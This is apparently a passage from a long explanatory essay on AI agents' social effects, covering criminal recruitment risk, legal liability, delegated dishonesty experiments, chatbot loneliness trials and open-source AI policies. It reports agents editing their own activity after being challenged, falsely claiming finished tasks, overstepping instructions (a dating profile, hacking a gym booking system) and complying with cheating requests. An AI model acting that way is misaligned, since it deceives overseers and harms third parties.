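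The evidence is mixed on whether agents can hide their activity and recover from failures. In AISI's July 2026 cyber test, an agent edited its earlier activity after someone challenged it, but AISI's security team still noticed unusual data leaving the machine. In the older replication tests, some models claimed to have finished tasks without doing anything, and others stopped early. Newer agents can be very persistent, but recovering from a failure usually means trying something else. The agent that pursued a rail refund for 12 weeks mostly kept writing to the same bank.

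### Why multiplying the steps can mislead

A long list of requirements makes success look unlikely. If p₁ is the chance that the first step works, and each later p is the chance that its step works *given that all the earlier ones did*, then

P(all six) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆.

With an invented figure of 70% for every step, the total is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. At 50% it would be under 2%.

The formula is correct, but people tend to estimate each step separately and forget to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. Steps that depend on the same skills are correlated. An agent that has already used deception to pass an identity check and recruited five people is probably capable, so its chance at the next step is better than average. Suppose that half of all agents succeed at each step 95% of the time and the other half 45%. The average is still 70%, but the chance of completing all six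 steps rises to 37%, and the capable half accounts for nearly all of that.

Retries make an even bigger difference.

| Assumption, with 70% average success per step | Chance that all six steps work |
|---|---|
| One independent attempt at each step | 12% |
| Half the agents at 95% per step, half at 45% | 37% |
| Up to three attempts at each step, and failures cost nothing | 85% |
| The same, but each failure has a 50% chance of exposing the plan | 31% |
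| The operator supplies the money and the identity, leaving four steps | 24% |

AISI's scoring also allowed for retries. In 15 of the 20 kinds of test, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds only 7% of the time would have that chance if its attempts were independent, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is about 52%. Failed attempts do no damage in a laboratory, but an agent that failed nine times to recruit an accomplice would leave nine people who remember being asked.

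The results in the table range from 12% to 85%, although the average for a single step is the same in every case. A forecast of 12% therefore mostly reflects an assumption about independence and retries.

### What anonymous messages can already do

People already recruit strangers online for serious crimes without AI. On 20 March 2024, a group of men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held aid and satellite equipment bound for Ukraine. According to the judge's sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025), accounts on the messaging app Telegram, acting for the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner, offered paid "missions" to Dylan Earl, who was 20. Earl passed the job to an online contact, Jake Reeves, who recruited his friend Nii Mensah. Mensah brought in two more men, one of whom found a driver. At the time, only Earl knew the reason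 for the arson. The judge put the overall damage at about £1.3 million.

The operation was clumsy. Whoever ran the Wagner accounts criticised the work and apparently refused to pay the full fee. Mensah said Reeves had offered him £20,000, but there was no evidence that he received it. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, CCTV, traffic cameras and phone analysis placed the men at the scene, where one of them had dropped a knife with his DNA on it. Mensah had streamed the fire to Earl, and police recovered the video. They arrested Earl three weeks after the attack, while he was planning another one. The five men convicted of the arson received between seven and 17 years in prison.

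A similar case followed in May 2025, when fires damaged a car and two properties linked to Keir Starmer, the prime minister. The Irish Times' *Two found guilty of conspiring to carry out arson attacks* (2026) reports that a Russian-speaking figure called "El Money" had offered to pay the men involved. According to LBC's *Two Ukrainian proxies guilty of arson attacks targeting Keir Starmer*, El Money had earlier given one of them, Roman Lavrynovych, smaller paid tasks such as racist graffiti. Lavrynovych told the court he didn't know who Starmer was and needed money for his sick father, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainian man found guilty of setting UK PM Starmer’s property on fire* (2026). Police charged him a week after the first fire.

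Prosecutors never identified the handler, El Money, who escaped, according to the headline of ABC News' *Man who set fire to homes linked to PM jailed* (2026). London's head of counter-terrorism policing said there was no evidence of state backing, but the BBC, as cited in Dumitrescu's *Court finds Romanian, Ukrainian men guilty in Russia-linked arson attacks*, attributed the fires to a Russian state campaign.

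German authorities call such recruits "throwaway agents". In August 2026 a court in Stuttgart sentenced one to 15 months for preparing arson attacks on transport routes (Simsek 2026, *Ukrainian man sentenced in Germany over alleged Russian sabotage plot*). The court found that he had acted for Russian intelligence, and it acquitted two other men.

These cases show that an anonymous account can get strangers to commit serious crimes in a country its owner never enters. They don't show how often this works, because unsolved attacks don't come to trial. A language model could write most of what the handlers wrote and message many people at once. But Wagner also had an organisation, including a Telegram channel with more than 500,000 subscribers where it could advertise, and much of the Leyton recruiting was then between people who knew each other. An agent with a marketplace account has neither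 advantage, and it would still need someone like Earl.

### The sceptics' case

One reason to doubt that an agent could do serious harm this way is that agents still make basic mistakes. Luna lost its own staff handbook and tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, and Fry's agent spent over $100 without managing to buy paperclips. Mistakes like these would probably ruin a secret plan that depends on several people doing the right thing at the right time, though a shop can survive them. An agent also can't check in person on a worker who stops replying.

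The payments and the software also leave evidence. Investigators can trace a card to its holder, and a marketplace has records of who posted a job and who did it. The harness may store every step the agent took, and Krook notes that courts can order AI companies to preserve chat logs. A human ringleader rarely keeps such a complete record of the crime. An operator who runs an open-weight model on a private machine and pays in cryptocurrency leaves less evidence, but investigators may still be able to trace the hired people through their faces, phones and cars.

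Workers can also refuse, talk or report what they know. Petro Pochynok, whom the jury cleared in the Starmer case, said he had expected to help someone with heavy suitcases. He ran away when Lavrynovych handed him a phone to film with. In the Leyton case, Reeves boasted to a close friend. Each additional worker increases the risk of exposure. If each of ten workers has a 5% chance of going to the police, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. Dividing the work lowers the risk because workers who notice nothing odd won't think to report it, but they may recognise their errand in the news afterwards. Some people who know about a plan also stay silent. Ashton Evans and Earl discussed Earl's next plan, to attack a Russian dissident's businesses in London, and a jury convicted Evans of failing to disclose what he knew.

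AI would probably add less to sabotage than to romance fraud. In romance fraud, conversation takes up most of the staff's time, so automating it could change the business. In sabotage, the main expense is persuading someone to risk prison, and the handler's typing costs almost nothing compared with a £20,000 fee. An agent would help most where its operator lacks an organisation, or where the errands are so innocent that workers charge ordinary prices.

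This argument is strong when an agent plans and completes a serious crime alone. It is weaker when a human criminal uses an agent for part of the work, because that person can supply money, correct mistakes and choose recruits. Being traceable also prevents less harm than it may seem to, since police in both London cases made arrests after the fires. The threat of prison may deter later recruits, but there is no reason to expect it to deter an AI agent.

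### Who is guilty when the workers didn't know?

Krook, a legal researcher at the University of Antwerp, asks who would be criminally responsible if such a plan succeeded. He works mainly from English law and sets out five scenarios.

| Scenario | User | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent commits a crime in pursuit of a lawful goal | Not liable | Not liable | Depends on knowledge |
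| The user wants a crime | Liable | Possibly, for negligence | Depends on knowledge or wilful ignorance |
| Nobody can identify the user | Not liable | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several users give instructions | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge or wilful ignorance |
| Agents direct other agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

In the first scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and it hires people to set up a pyramid scheme. The second scenario has a partial precedent. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. That attack was digital and did not involve hiring people to run errands.

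Krook counts the agent as a fourth party, which gives 20 outcomes across his five scenarios. The party is clearly liable in one outcome, might be liable in ten, and isn't liable in nine. He concludes that the law has a "responsibility gap", but this count overstates the gap. Five of the nine outcomes are for the agent, which the law treats as property and which can't be convicted in any scenario. At least one human is or might be liable in every scenario. When nobody can identify the user, the problem is evidence, as it is with El Money, whom an English court could try if police found him.

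The gap exists when the AI agent chose the crime and no worker knew about it. English law normally deals with unknowing helpers through the doctrine of the *innocent agent*, where "agent" has the older meaning of a person who acts for another. Someone who uses an innocent person to carry out a crime is guilty as if they had done it themselves. The innocent person might be a child under ten, legally insane, or unaware of the facts that make the act a crime. In the old case of Saunders and Archer, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the man of murder.

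The doctrine works well enough if the operator wanted the crime. The operator takes the place of the husband, the software is one more instrument, and the unknowing worker goes free. But the doctrine requires someone behind the act with a guilty mind, and there is no such person if the operator gave a lawful instruction and the agent chose the crime. A prosecutor could try charging the operator with criminal negligence, which depends on whether the operator should have foreseen the danger. That will become easier to prove as more people learn how agents overreach.

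The same difficulty arises with encouragement. In R v Chail (2023), a chatbot had praised a man's plan to kill the Queen. Krook argues that a person who said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory, because English law requires very little encouragement for that kind of guilt. The judge accepted that the chatbot's words were part of the reason the man acted, but didn't decide whether the AI could be culpable.

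The doctrine also protects fewer workers than the word "unknowing" suggests. It covers someone whose errand seemed lawful, but a person who suspects a crime and avoids asking may still be liable. The Leyton arsonists knew they were starting a fire but didn't know why. In the Central Criminal Court's remarks, the judge treated the arson as connected to terrorism for all five men, because the statute doesn't require each offender to know the purpose. The connection added less to their sentences because they were ignorant of it. The judge compared them to a burglar hired to steal a locked case, who is responsible for whatever turns out to be inside. Someone who knowingly commits a small crime for an AI agent could be in the same position.

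Krook rejects punishing agents, since a user could start another copy. He proposes strict liability, which means guilt without proof of intent, for developers whose agents cause large-scale harm, and for users and workers where the risks are common knowledge. He would also make it an offence to knowingly bypass a model's safeguards. Applying strict liability to workers seems the weakest of these proposals, because they usually know least about the plan and may have earned only a few dollars from it. Krook himself expects that when nobody can identify the user, the authorities will have a strong incentive to blame the worker, the only person they can find.

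## How do agents change the way people deal with one another?

Most people who deal with agents will get a message that software may have written for a landlord, a colleague or a date, or will give an awkward task to an agent of their own. They will never encounter an agent run by a criminal. Some of the evidence on how agents change relationships comes from experiments, in which researchers randomly choose who deals with a machine. Some comes from observational studies, which record what people did without isolating the cause. The rest is conjecture, based on single cases or on how agents work.

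### Strangers

Researchers mostly use economic games to test whether people cooperate with a stranger they know to be an AI. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 people played repeated games of this kind in a laboratory, against either GPT-5.2 or another participant. People who couldn't communicate with the AI cooperated 49% of the time. One chat before the game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than a percentage point.

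With chat, people cooperated with the AI no less than with a human. But the human pairs always had chat, so the experiment can't show whether people trust a silent AI less than a silent person. In an earlier set of two-player games, Dvorak and colleagues found that people behaved less prosocially across the board when they learned that the second player was GPT, according to the summary in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025). The later result may differ because of the chat, the newer model or the repeated play, and nobody has varied all three in one experiment.

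People also tended to cooperate with the AI whatever it did, whereas with a human partner they tended to reciprocate. This did them little harm, because GPT-5.2 began by cooperating and rarely defected first. The same habit would be risky in a market with agents like Claude Opus 5, which broke a truce in the simulated vending business.

The label "AI" may matter even less in a group. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that people's contributions depended on how the group behaved, not on whether one teammate was labelled an AI. Participants with an AI-labelled teammate felt only slightly less pressure to conform. They saw only the group's combined results, so they couldn't have singled out that teammate for punishment.

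Outside the laboratory, people often suspect they are dealing with an AI but don't know for sure. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak et al., 2024) includes an experiment closer to this situation, in which participants could delegate their decisions to an AI and expected others to do the same. They delegated 42% of decisions when the other player couldn't tell and 38% when the other player could. The difference is small, but it suggests that some people hide their use of AI because they expect worse treatment if they admit it. If they are right, people who admit using AI are at a disadvantage to those who hide it.

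Suspicion also falls on people who aren't using AI. In the listening study mentioned earlier, people recognised 71.2% of fake voices and 64.1% of real ones. If people did as well on the phone, and one call in ten came from an AI, then out of 1,000 calls they would correctly suspect about 71 of the 100 AI callers and wrongly suspect about 323 of the 900 human ones. About four in five of the callers they suspected would be real people, who would have to prove they were human to continue the conversation.

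Volunteers who run open-source software projects already ask for this kind of proof. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) analysed 281 sets of rules on AI from popular projects and well-known organisations. At the testing tool Vitest, maintainers label a contribution "maybe automated" if it seems to come entirely from an AI, and it closes after three days unless a person responds. Mypy's maintainers close mostly machine-written contributions from newcomers. PocketBase temporarily stopped taking code from anyone except existing collaborators. The maintainers of Requests permanently ban accounts that behave like bots, "whether they belong to a human or not".

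A three-day deadline is a small burden for someone who is watching the page. Rules like PocketBase's are a bigger burden for newcomers, who have no record to point to and can't build one, though established contributors hardly notice them. Hora and colleagues record the rules but not their effects, so it's conjecture that honest beginners give up. They say it's unclear whether projects can keep restricting newcomers without harming themselves in the long run.

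### Friends, partners and dates

An agent can be a go-between in any relationship that people conduct through messages. In the simplest case, it drafts a reply that a person reads and sends. With more freedom, it reads incoming messages, answers them and decides which ones to show its operator. It can also contact people its operator has never heard of.

In February 2026, Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student and start-up founder in California, discovered that his AI agent had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a site where agents look for dates for their owners, and had begun screening candidates. He had installed OpenClaw to explore what it could do and told his agent to join Moltbook and other platforms. According to The Straits Times' *When machines do the flirting*, the profile described Luo as someone who would build you a custom AI tool and then take you on "a midnight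 ride to watch the city lights". Luo, who hadn't had a match, said that he was looking for love but that the profile didn't show who he really was.

This looks more like overreach than delegation, judged by what the instruction stated or plainly implied. Someone could call it delegation because "other platforms" literally includes a dating site, but few people who ask software to try out some websites expect it to look for dates on their behalf. The account comes from Luo, who works in the industry, and no logs accompany it. Even if he had wanted the profile, anyone who matched with him would have known him only through a description he considered false.

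A person, rather than an agent, probably caused the more serious harm on MoltMatch. The third "most wanted" profile, "June Wu", used photographs of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia who had no agent and didn't use dating apps. Andy Chun, a professor of digital innovation, thought someone had linked an agent to a fake X account containing her pictures. Agents could swipe, match, message and tip on the site, but none of those actions would have produced the photographs.

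Companies already deceive daters on a much larger scale than this. CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) describes a studio in China that ran more than 20 versions of a dating app for Americans, in which three out of four profiles were AI. The studio hired real people mainly for video calls, which software couldn't yet handle and which are one way people suggest to check that they're talking to a human.

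These single cases show that a go-between can misrepresent someone, but the effect on ordinary friendships is mostly conjecture. An apology matters partly because the sender noticed the harm and took some trouble over it. Suppose Ruth forgets her sister's birthday, and her agent finds the date in her mail and apologises for her within a minute. The agent may word the apology better than Ruth would, but if her sister finds out who wrote it, she can't take it as a sign that Ruth noticed or took any trouble. She may also start to wonder whether Ruth wrote her earlier messages.

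Software maintainers seem to feel the same way about replies. Hora and colleagues found that 98.2% of the rules covered code and 42.3% covered communication, such as answering a reviewer's question. Only about 15% of the rules that covered code forbade using AI for it, while about two-thirds of those that covered communication did. A maintainer can test code no matter who wrote it, but a reply is useful partly as evidence that the contributor understands the code, and a model's reply doesn't provide that evidence. One project's maintainers changed their rules to "make human communication mandatory". Maintainers have too much to read, so friends and partners may be more forgiving of replies written by AI.

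Recipients can also misjudge a sender when they don't suspect AI. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) used pairs of paragraphs in which the same writer addressed the same proposition, once alone and once with AI help. In its trust experiment, 802 readers saw paragraphs that the researchers attributed to another participant, which separates the effect of the wording from the effect of knowing about the AI. If the wording alone changes how people see the writer, as the title indicates, then under a rule requiring senders to disclose AI help, recipients would learn that their impression may be wrong but not in which direction.

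### Cheating without giving the order

The best experimental evidence in this area is about people who act on others through a machine. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments. In the basic task, a person privately sees the result of a die roll and reports it, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. They do this ten times, and nobody checks their reports.

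In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report them, giving it instructions in one of three ways. In a second study, another 801 people chose whether to delegate, and the results were very similar.

| Who reported, and how people instructed the machine | What the person had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The person, without a machine | Report ten rolls | About 95% |
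| Machine, by rules | State which number to report for each of the six results | About 75% |
| Machine, by examples | Choose a set of past reports to train it on: accurate, sometimes inflated, or always 6 | About 50% |
| Machine, by goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

An honest person earns 10 × 3.5 = 35 cents on average, and someone who always reports a 6 earns 60. Cheating could therefore add at most about 25 cents on average, however the person gave instructions. If a person cheats when the gain *G* is larger than their moral reluctance *m*, then *m* must have fallen, because *G* stayed the same.

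Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that a vague goal lets a person gain from cheating without ordering it. Instead of writing an explicit instruction to lie, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6", the person can turn a dial towards profit. This states only a preference that most people share, and the machine satisfies it by lying. The person can then avoid seeing themselves as a liar, and can tell others that they never asked for a lie.

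Two results fit this explanation less well. Honesty fell by 20 points even when people had to write out the false reports as rules, which the researchers hadn't expected. Delegating the report may make lying easier even without deniability. The researchers also predicted that more people would delegate when the instructions could be vague, but about half did so with every method. People apparently didn't delegate in order to cheat, though many used the machine to cheat once they had it.

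The dial may also exaggerate the effect. It had five notches between its two ends, and someone who chose a middle one may not have thought of it as a request for false reports. But the result held when the researchers changed the dial's labels, and when they analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

The third study tested instructions in ordinary language, which is how operators normally instruct agents. In it, 390 people wrote instructions for a human and for a machine. They classified about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, close to the rate for written rules, and didn't ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from humans. In a fourth study, people earned money by sorting numbers and then gave instructions on how much of it to declare for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They wanted machines to declare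 82.9% of the income and humans 85.0%, a small but significant difference.

When a person asked for full cheating, human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of requests, although refusing cost them money. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests in the die task, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. In the tax task, the models complied about 60% of the time. The gap between humans and models remained when the researchers gave the models the instructions meant for people and gave people those meant for models.

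Of 100 people told to falsify dice results, at least 60 would refuse, while only about five of 100 such requests to the models would fail. Replacing an employee with software therefore makes it easier for a dishonest employer to cheat, and the total amount of cheating could rise even if nobody's intentions got worse.

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often. But GPT-4, the oldest, responded best to added warnings against dishonesty, so newer models aren't necessarily more honest. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed directly after the person's own instructions, and few operators who want to cheat would add one. The experiments also involved only pennies and had no identifiable victim, apart from a charity in the tax task. Afterwards, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time,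 including a majority of those who had cheated.

An August 2026 report, *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026), suggests what the same mechanism could look like outside a laboratory. It describes an agent that removed someone from a waiting list. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the agent was asked to book a class for its user, and it apologised afterwards. If the story is accurate, the user stood to benefit from a stranger's loss without having ordered anything improper. This differs from the dial because the user may never have imagined that the agent could do it, though the stranger loses the place either way.

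People also behave differently when a machine is checking on them. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) replicated a finding that people who intend to cheat choose a machine to verify their claims if nobody tells them how the machine works. When the rules were unclear, participants cheated by smaller amounts if a human took part in the checking. If a tax office replaced its inspectors with an unexplained system, it might catch more false returns, but people might also make larger false claims.

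### Does talking to an AI reduce contact with people?

Almost all research on the relationship between a person and the agent itself covers chatbots that only talk. In the best-known trial, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab measured loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). According to New Atlas, the 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks.

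Two press accounts that seem to contradict each other on loneliness can both be true. Fortune (2025) quotes the finding that higher daily use went with more loneliness and dependence and less socialising. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, a newsletter summary, reports that using ChatGPT was associated with reduced loneliness. People may on average have become less lonely over the month while the heaviest users remained lonelier than the rest.

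Neither finding shows what effect ChatGPT had, because the trial's evidence on loneliness is mainly observational. The researchers randomised features such as the model's personality and whether people typed or spoke, but participants chose how long to chat, and lonely people may have chatted more. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so a general improvement could have been due to the time of year.

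Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, controlled the chatbot's behaviour more precisely. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a direction *v* in these numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship, for instance by joking, claiming feelings or showing interest in the user. They then changed each internal state *h* to

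h + λv,

where λ runs from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). A group of 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

The warm versions were 11 points out of 100 more engaging at first, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. Attachment, however, increased. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations was about 6 points higher with warm versions and grew over the month, especially in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking". Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve psychosocial health.

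*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) describes a trial that divided 296 first-semester students into three groups for two weeks. One group texted daily with another, randomly chosen first-year student. The second chatted with Sam, a bot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and the third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Both chat groups averaged about eight to ten messages, according to Gizmodo.

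Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Talking to Sam reduced loneliness no more than keeping a journal did, although it left students in a less negative mood. The bot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to show empathy in return to a person. The researchers suggest that people feel less lonely partly because they can support someone else. If so, an agent that writes all of a friend's sympathetic replies could make the exchange less helpful for the friend as well as for the person receiving them.

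There are simpler explanations. Unlike Sam, another first-year at the same university could become a friend in person, and people have more reason to write to a partner who might be disappointed by silence. Fortune (2026) quotes the behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley, who thinks that a chatbot can't give people the sense that someone knows them. This doesn't quite match Kirk and colleagues' results, in which warm versions made people feel about 10 points more understood than cold ones did. But that feeling faded over the month, and faster with the warm versions.

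None of these trials shows that chatbots make people lonelier, and the Canadian team warns against interpreting its trial that way. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises another trial, in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

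The evidence that chatbots replace human contact comes from a longer but weaker study. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Only 439 of them answered a second survey about a year later, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The paper reports that sustained companionship with an AI predicted less interaction with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. It corrects for dropout by estimating who was likely to leave, which works only if the estimate is right. Some users may also have turned to the app because their friendships were already failing.

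An agent that runs errands could have a larger effect than a chatbot, because it removes occasions for talking to people as well as giving users something else to talk to. Nobody in these studies had an agent do their shopping or make their phone calls, so this is still conjecture.

### Whose voices were on Moltbook?

A community has to judge thousands of accounts at once. Moltbook, the social network for agents, became famous after its accounts founded a religion based on crustaceans and published manifestos against humanity. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate how much of this came from people. The method uses OpenClaw's "heartbeat", a timer that wakes an agent every four hours or more to read the site and perhaps post. A person can tell an agent to post at any time, which breaks the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation,

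CoV = σ / μ,

where μ is the mean gap between an account's posts and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. An account with gaps of 4, 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours has a CoV of about 0.1, while one with gaps of 0.2, 9, 0.3, 14 and 0.5 hours has a CoV above 1.

| CoV | Li's interpretation | Share of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
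| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced, which included the religion and the manifestos, began with a clearly autonomous account.

The percentages are less reliable than their decimal places make them look, because an agent can post irregularly without anyone prompting it. If an agent posts every four hours from a laptop that its owner then shuts for the weekend, its gaps might be 4, 4, 4, 4 and 60 hours, which gives a CoV well above 1. A person can also write an advert and have an agent repeat it on every heartbeat, so regular posts can contain human-written content. Li found no association between timing and either promotional content or the characteristics of the owners' accounts. Li concludes that these capture separate kinds of human influence, but the result would look the same if timing were a poor measure of influence.

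Li's main support comes from a security breach that took Moltbook offline for 44 hours. Every owner then had to log their agent in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This is good evidence that accounts with irregular timing had attentive owners, but an attentive owner doesn't necessarily dictate the posts.

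The breach provided more direct evidence of human control. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, but the security company Wiz found that they belonged to roughly 17,000 human accounts, and journalists at 404 Media found that people could post as any agent. Li also found that four accounts had produced 32% of all comments. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) nevertheless treated the site as a society of more than two million agents with no human users involved, so its findings about agents may partly describe people.

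Researchers also mean different things by human steering. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and compares the result to a programmable persona. Li's method would count an agent as autonomous if it preached about lobsters on schedule, even if its file told it to preach about them. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that agents changed their behaviour overnight when their instructions set strict limits, but mostly ignored gentle guidance. It attributes other habits, such as flattery and a uniform vocabulary, to the models, because these persisted when the instructions changed.

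*Let There Be Claws* (2026) concluded in February that public posts alone can't establish how far the agents made their own decisions, and *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) still held that view in November. All of this is observation from outside, but many readers who took the manifestos as the views of machines were probably reading what a person had wanted to say.

### How open-source projects changed their rules

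Open-source maintainers have to decide whether to accept code from agents, because somebody has to review it. In the best-known dispute, an agent attacked Scott Shambaugh in a blog post. His project, matplotlib, already prohibited contributions from autonomous agents when it rejected the agent's code, according to *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026).

Most projects had no such rule yet. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 separate AI policy files over time. Projects created 8 of them in 2025 and 84 in 2026, and had already revised about half. Among the 281 sets of rules in the main sample, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code and 14.9% forbid it. But 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing and understanding the code, and 48.8% require contributors to disclose their use of AI.

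Hora and colleagues conclude that autonomous agents "remain largely forbidden", but they found relatively few explicit bans. Of the 188 countermeasures they list against low-quality AI work, about 26 (13.8%) ban such agents, so at most about 9% of the 281 rules contain a ban. Their conclusion depends on the much more common requirement for human involvement, which an unsupervised agent can't meet.

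Some maintainers address the agents directly. In their project's rules, the maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, instruct any fully autonomous agent to stop and remove the project from its list of targets. This uses the same weakness as prompt injection, but for a purpose that most owners would accept. It doesn't stop agents that don't read the file. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, instead block people who submit bad AI work and name them on a public list that other projects can use. A beginner who relied too much on an agent once could therefore get a bad reputation in projects they have never contributed to.

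The rules may be loosening slightly. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 78% of 118 policies permitted AI, compared with 83.3% in the later one. The later sample included more projects, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that any project changed its policy. At least one did, replacing a ban on AI-generated contributions with instructions for agents.

### Who could gain

Agents could also make some dealings fairer. People who hate haggling, or who do it badly, often pay more than those who enjoy it. In Anthropic's office market, an agent's model mattered more than whether it was told to bargain hard, so a timid person with a good agent might do as well as a pushy one. This is an inference from one experiment, and the advantage would shift from confident people to those who pay for better models.

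Isolated people may benefit from AI companions more than the students did. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on the Canadian trial, notes that university students have many chances to meet people, and that AI companions could be valuable for others, such as elderly adults. For someone who would otherwise speak to nobody, it may be more appropriate to compare the chatbot with the journal than with the fellow student. Sam did no better than the journal on loneliness, but it improved students' mood. A trial with housebound people could test whether the improvement in mood matters more to them.

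The case that agents help disabled people rests more on what agents can do than on measured results. A person who can't speak easily could have an agent phone a clinic, and someone who can't use a mouse could have it fill in a benefits form. Staff would have good reason to cooperate with such an agent, but a rule against bots could shut it out. The maintainers of Requests say they will ban an account for behaving like a bot, even if it belongs to a human. They are thinking of spam, but a similar rule at a clinic or benefits office would harm people who can't take part without software.

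Agents could also take over tedious chores, which would leave people more time for friends if they chose to spend it that way. But running errands involves talking briefly with shopkeepers, clerks and neighbours, and the Canadian trial suggests that even brief exchanges with a near-stranger can reduce loneliness. Someone who delegates every errand would have to find that contact elsewhere. People who can't leave the house, or who find every phone call exhausting, would lose less by delegating because they already have fewer of these exchanges.

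## Who is answerable for an agent's acts, and what rules and checks exist?

Suppose Ruth's errand had gone badly. Her agent tells Dennis the parcel is small, although the post office's notice gives its weight as 28 kilograms, and he has to spend $18 on a taxi to get it to her neighbour. He sends the photograph of the label, but the agent never releases the $25. Ruth didn't ask for any of this and, because she is abroad, doesn't know it happened.

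### Who owes Dennis the $25?

An AI agent can't owe anyone money because it isn't a legal person. JURIST's commentary on RentAHuman, by an Iranian lawyer who had signed up as a worker, concludes that no contract or labour law was written to govern an agent hiring a person. But somebody always holds the agent's accounts, and American lawmakers dealt with much of the contract question in 1999.

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Under the Massachusetts version, in the General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two electronic agents can make a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.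 An electronic agent can also make a contract with an individual, for example one who has reason to know that his actions will lead the agent to complete the deal. Since this is only an example, someone who doesn't know he is dealing with an agent can probably still make a contract with it.

The Act treats what the agent does as the act of the person using it, as with any other tool. Ruth therefore owes the $25, whether or not she read the messages. The drafters anticipated in their notes that artificial intelligence might one day produce agents that act autonomously, and left it to the courts to interpret the definition accordingly. JURIST's claim is too strong for this part of the case.

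The Act would also let Dennis withdraw if he had mistyped his price and Ruth's agent had given him no chance to correct it, provided he told her promptly and hadn't benefited from the mistake. Ruth has no matching right when her agent makes the error, and would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

If Ruth had set a limit of $40 and the agent had promised Dennis $60, she would probably owe the $60. When a human representative exceeds their instructions, the person they represent is usually still bound if they gave the other side reason to think the representative had authority. Ruth gave the agent her account and let it negotiate, and Dennis couldn't have seen the limit. Prompt injection is a harder case. If a stranger's hidden text made the agent hire Dennis for a job Ruth never wanted, the deal looks partly like her tool's act and partly like the act of someone who broke into her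 account.

### Who pays for the taxi?

The false description of the parcel is a separate wrong. The closest ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and a chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket. He bought two flights, applied within a week and learned that the airline didn't give the discount after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page with the correct policy.

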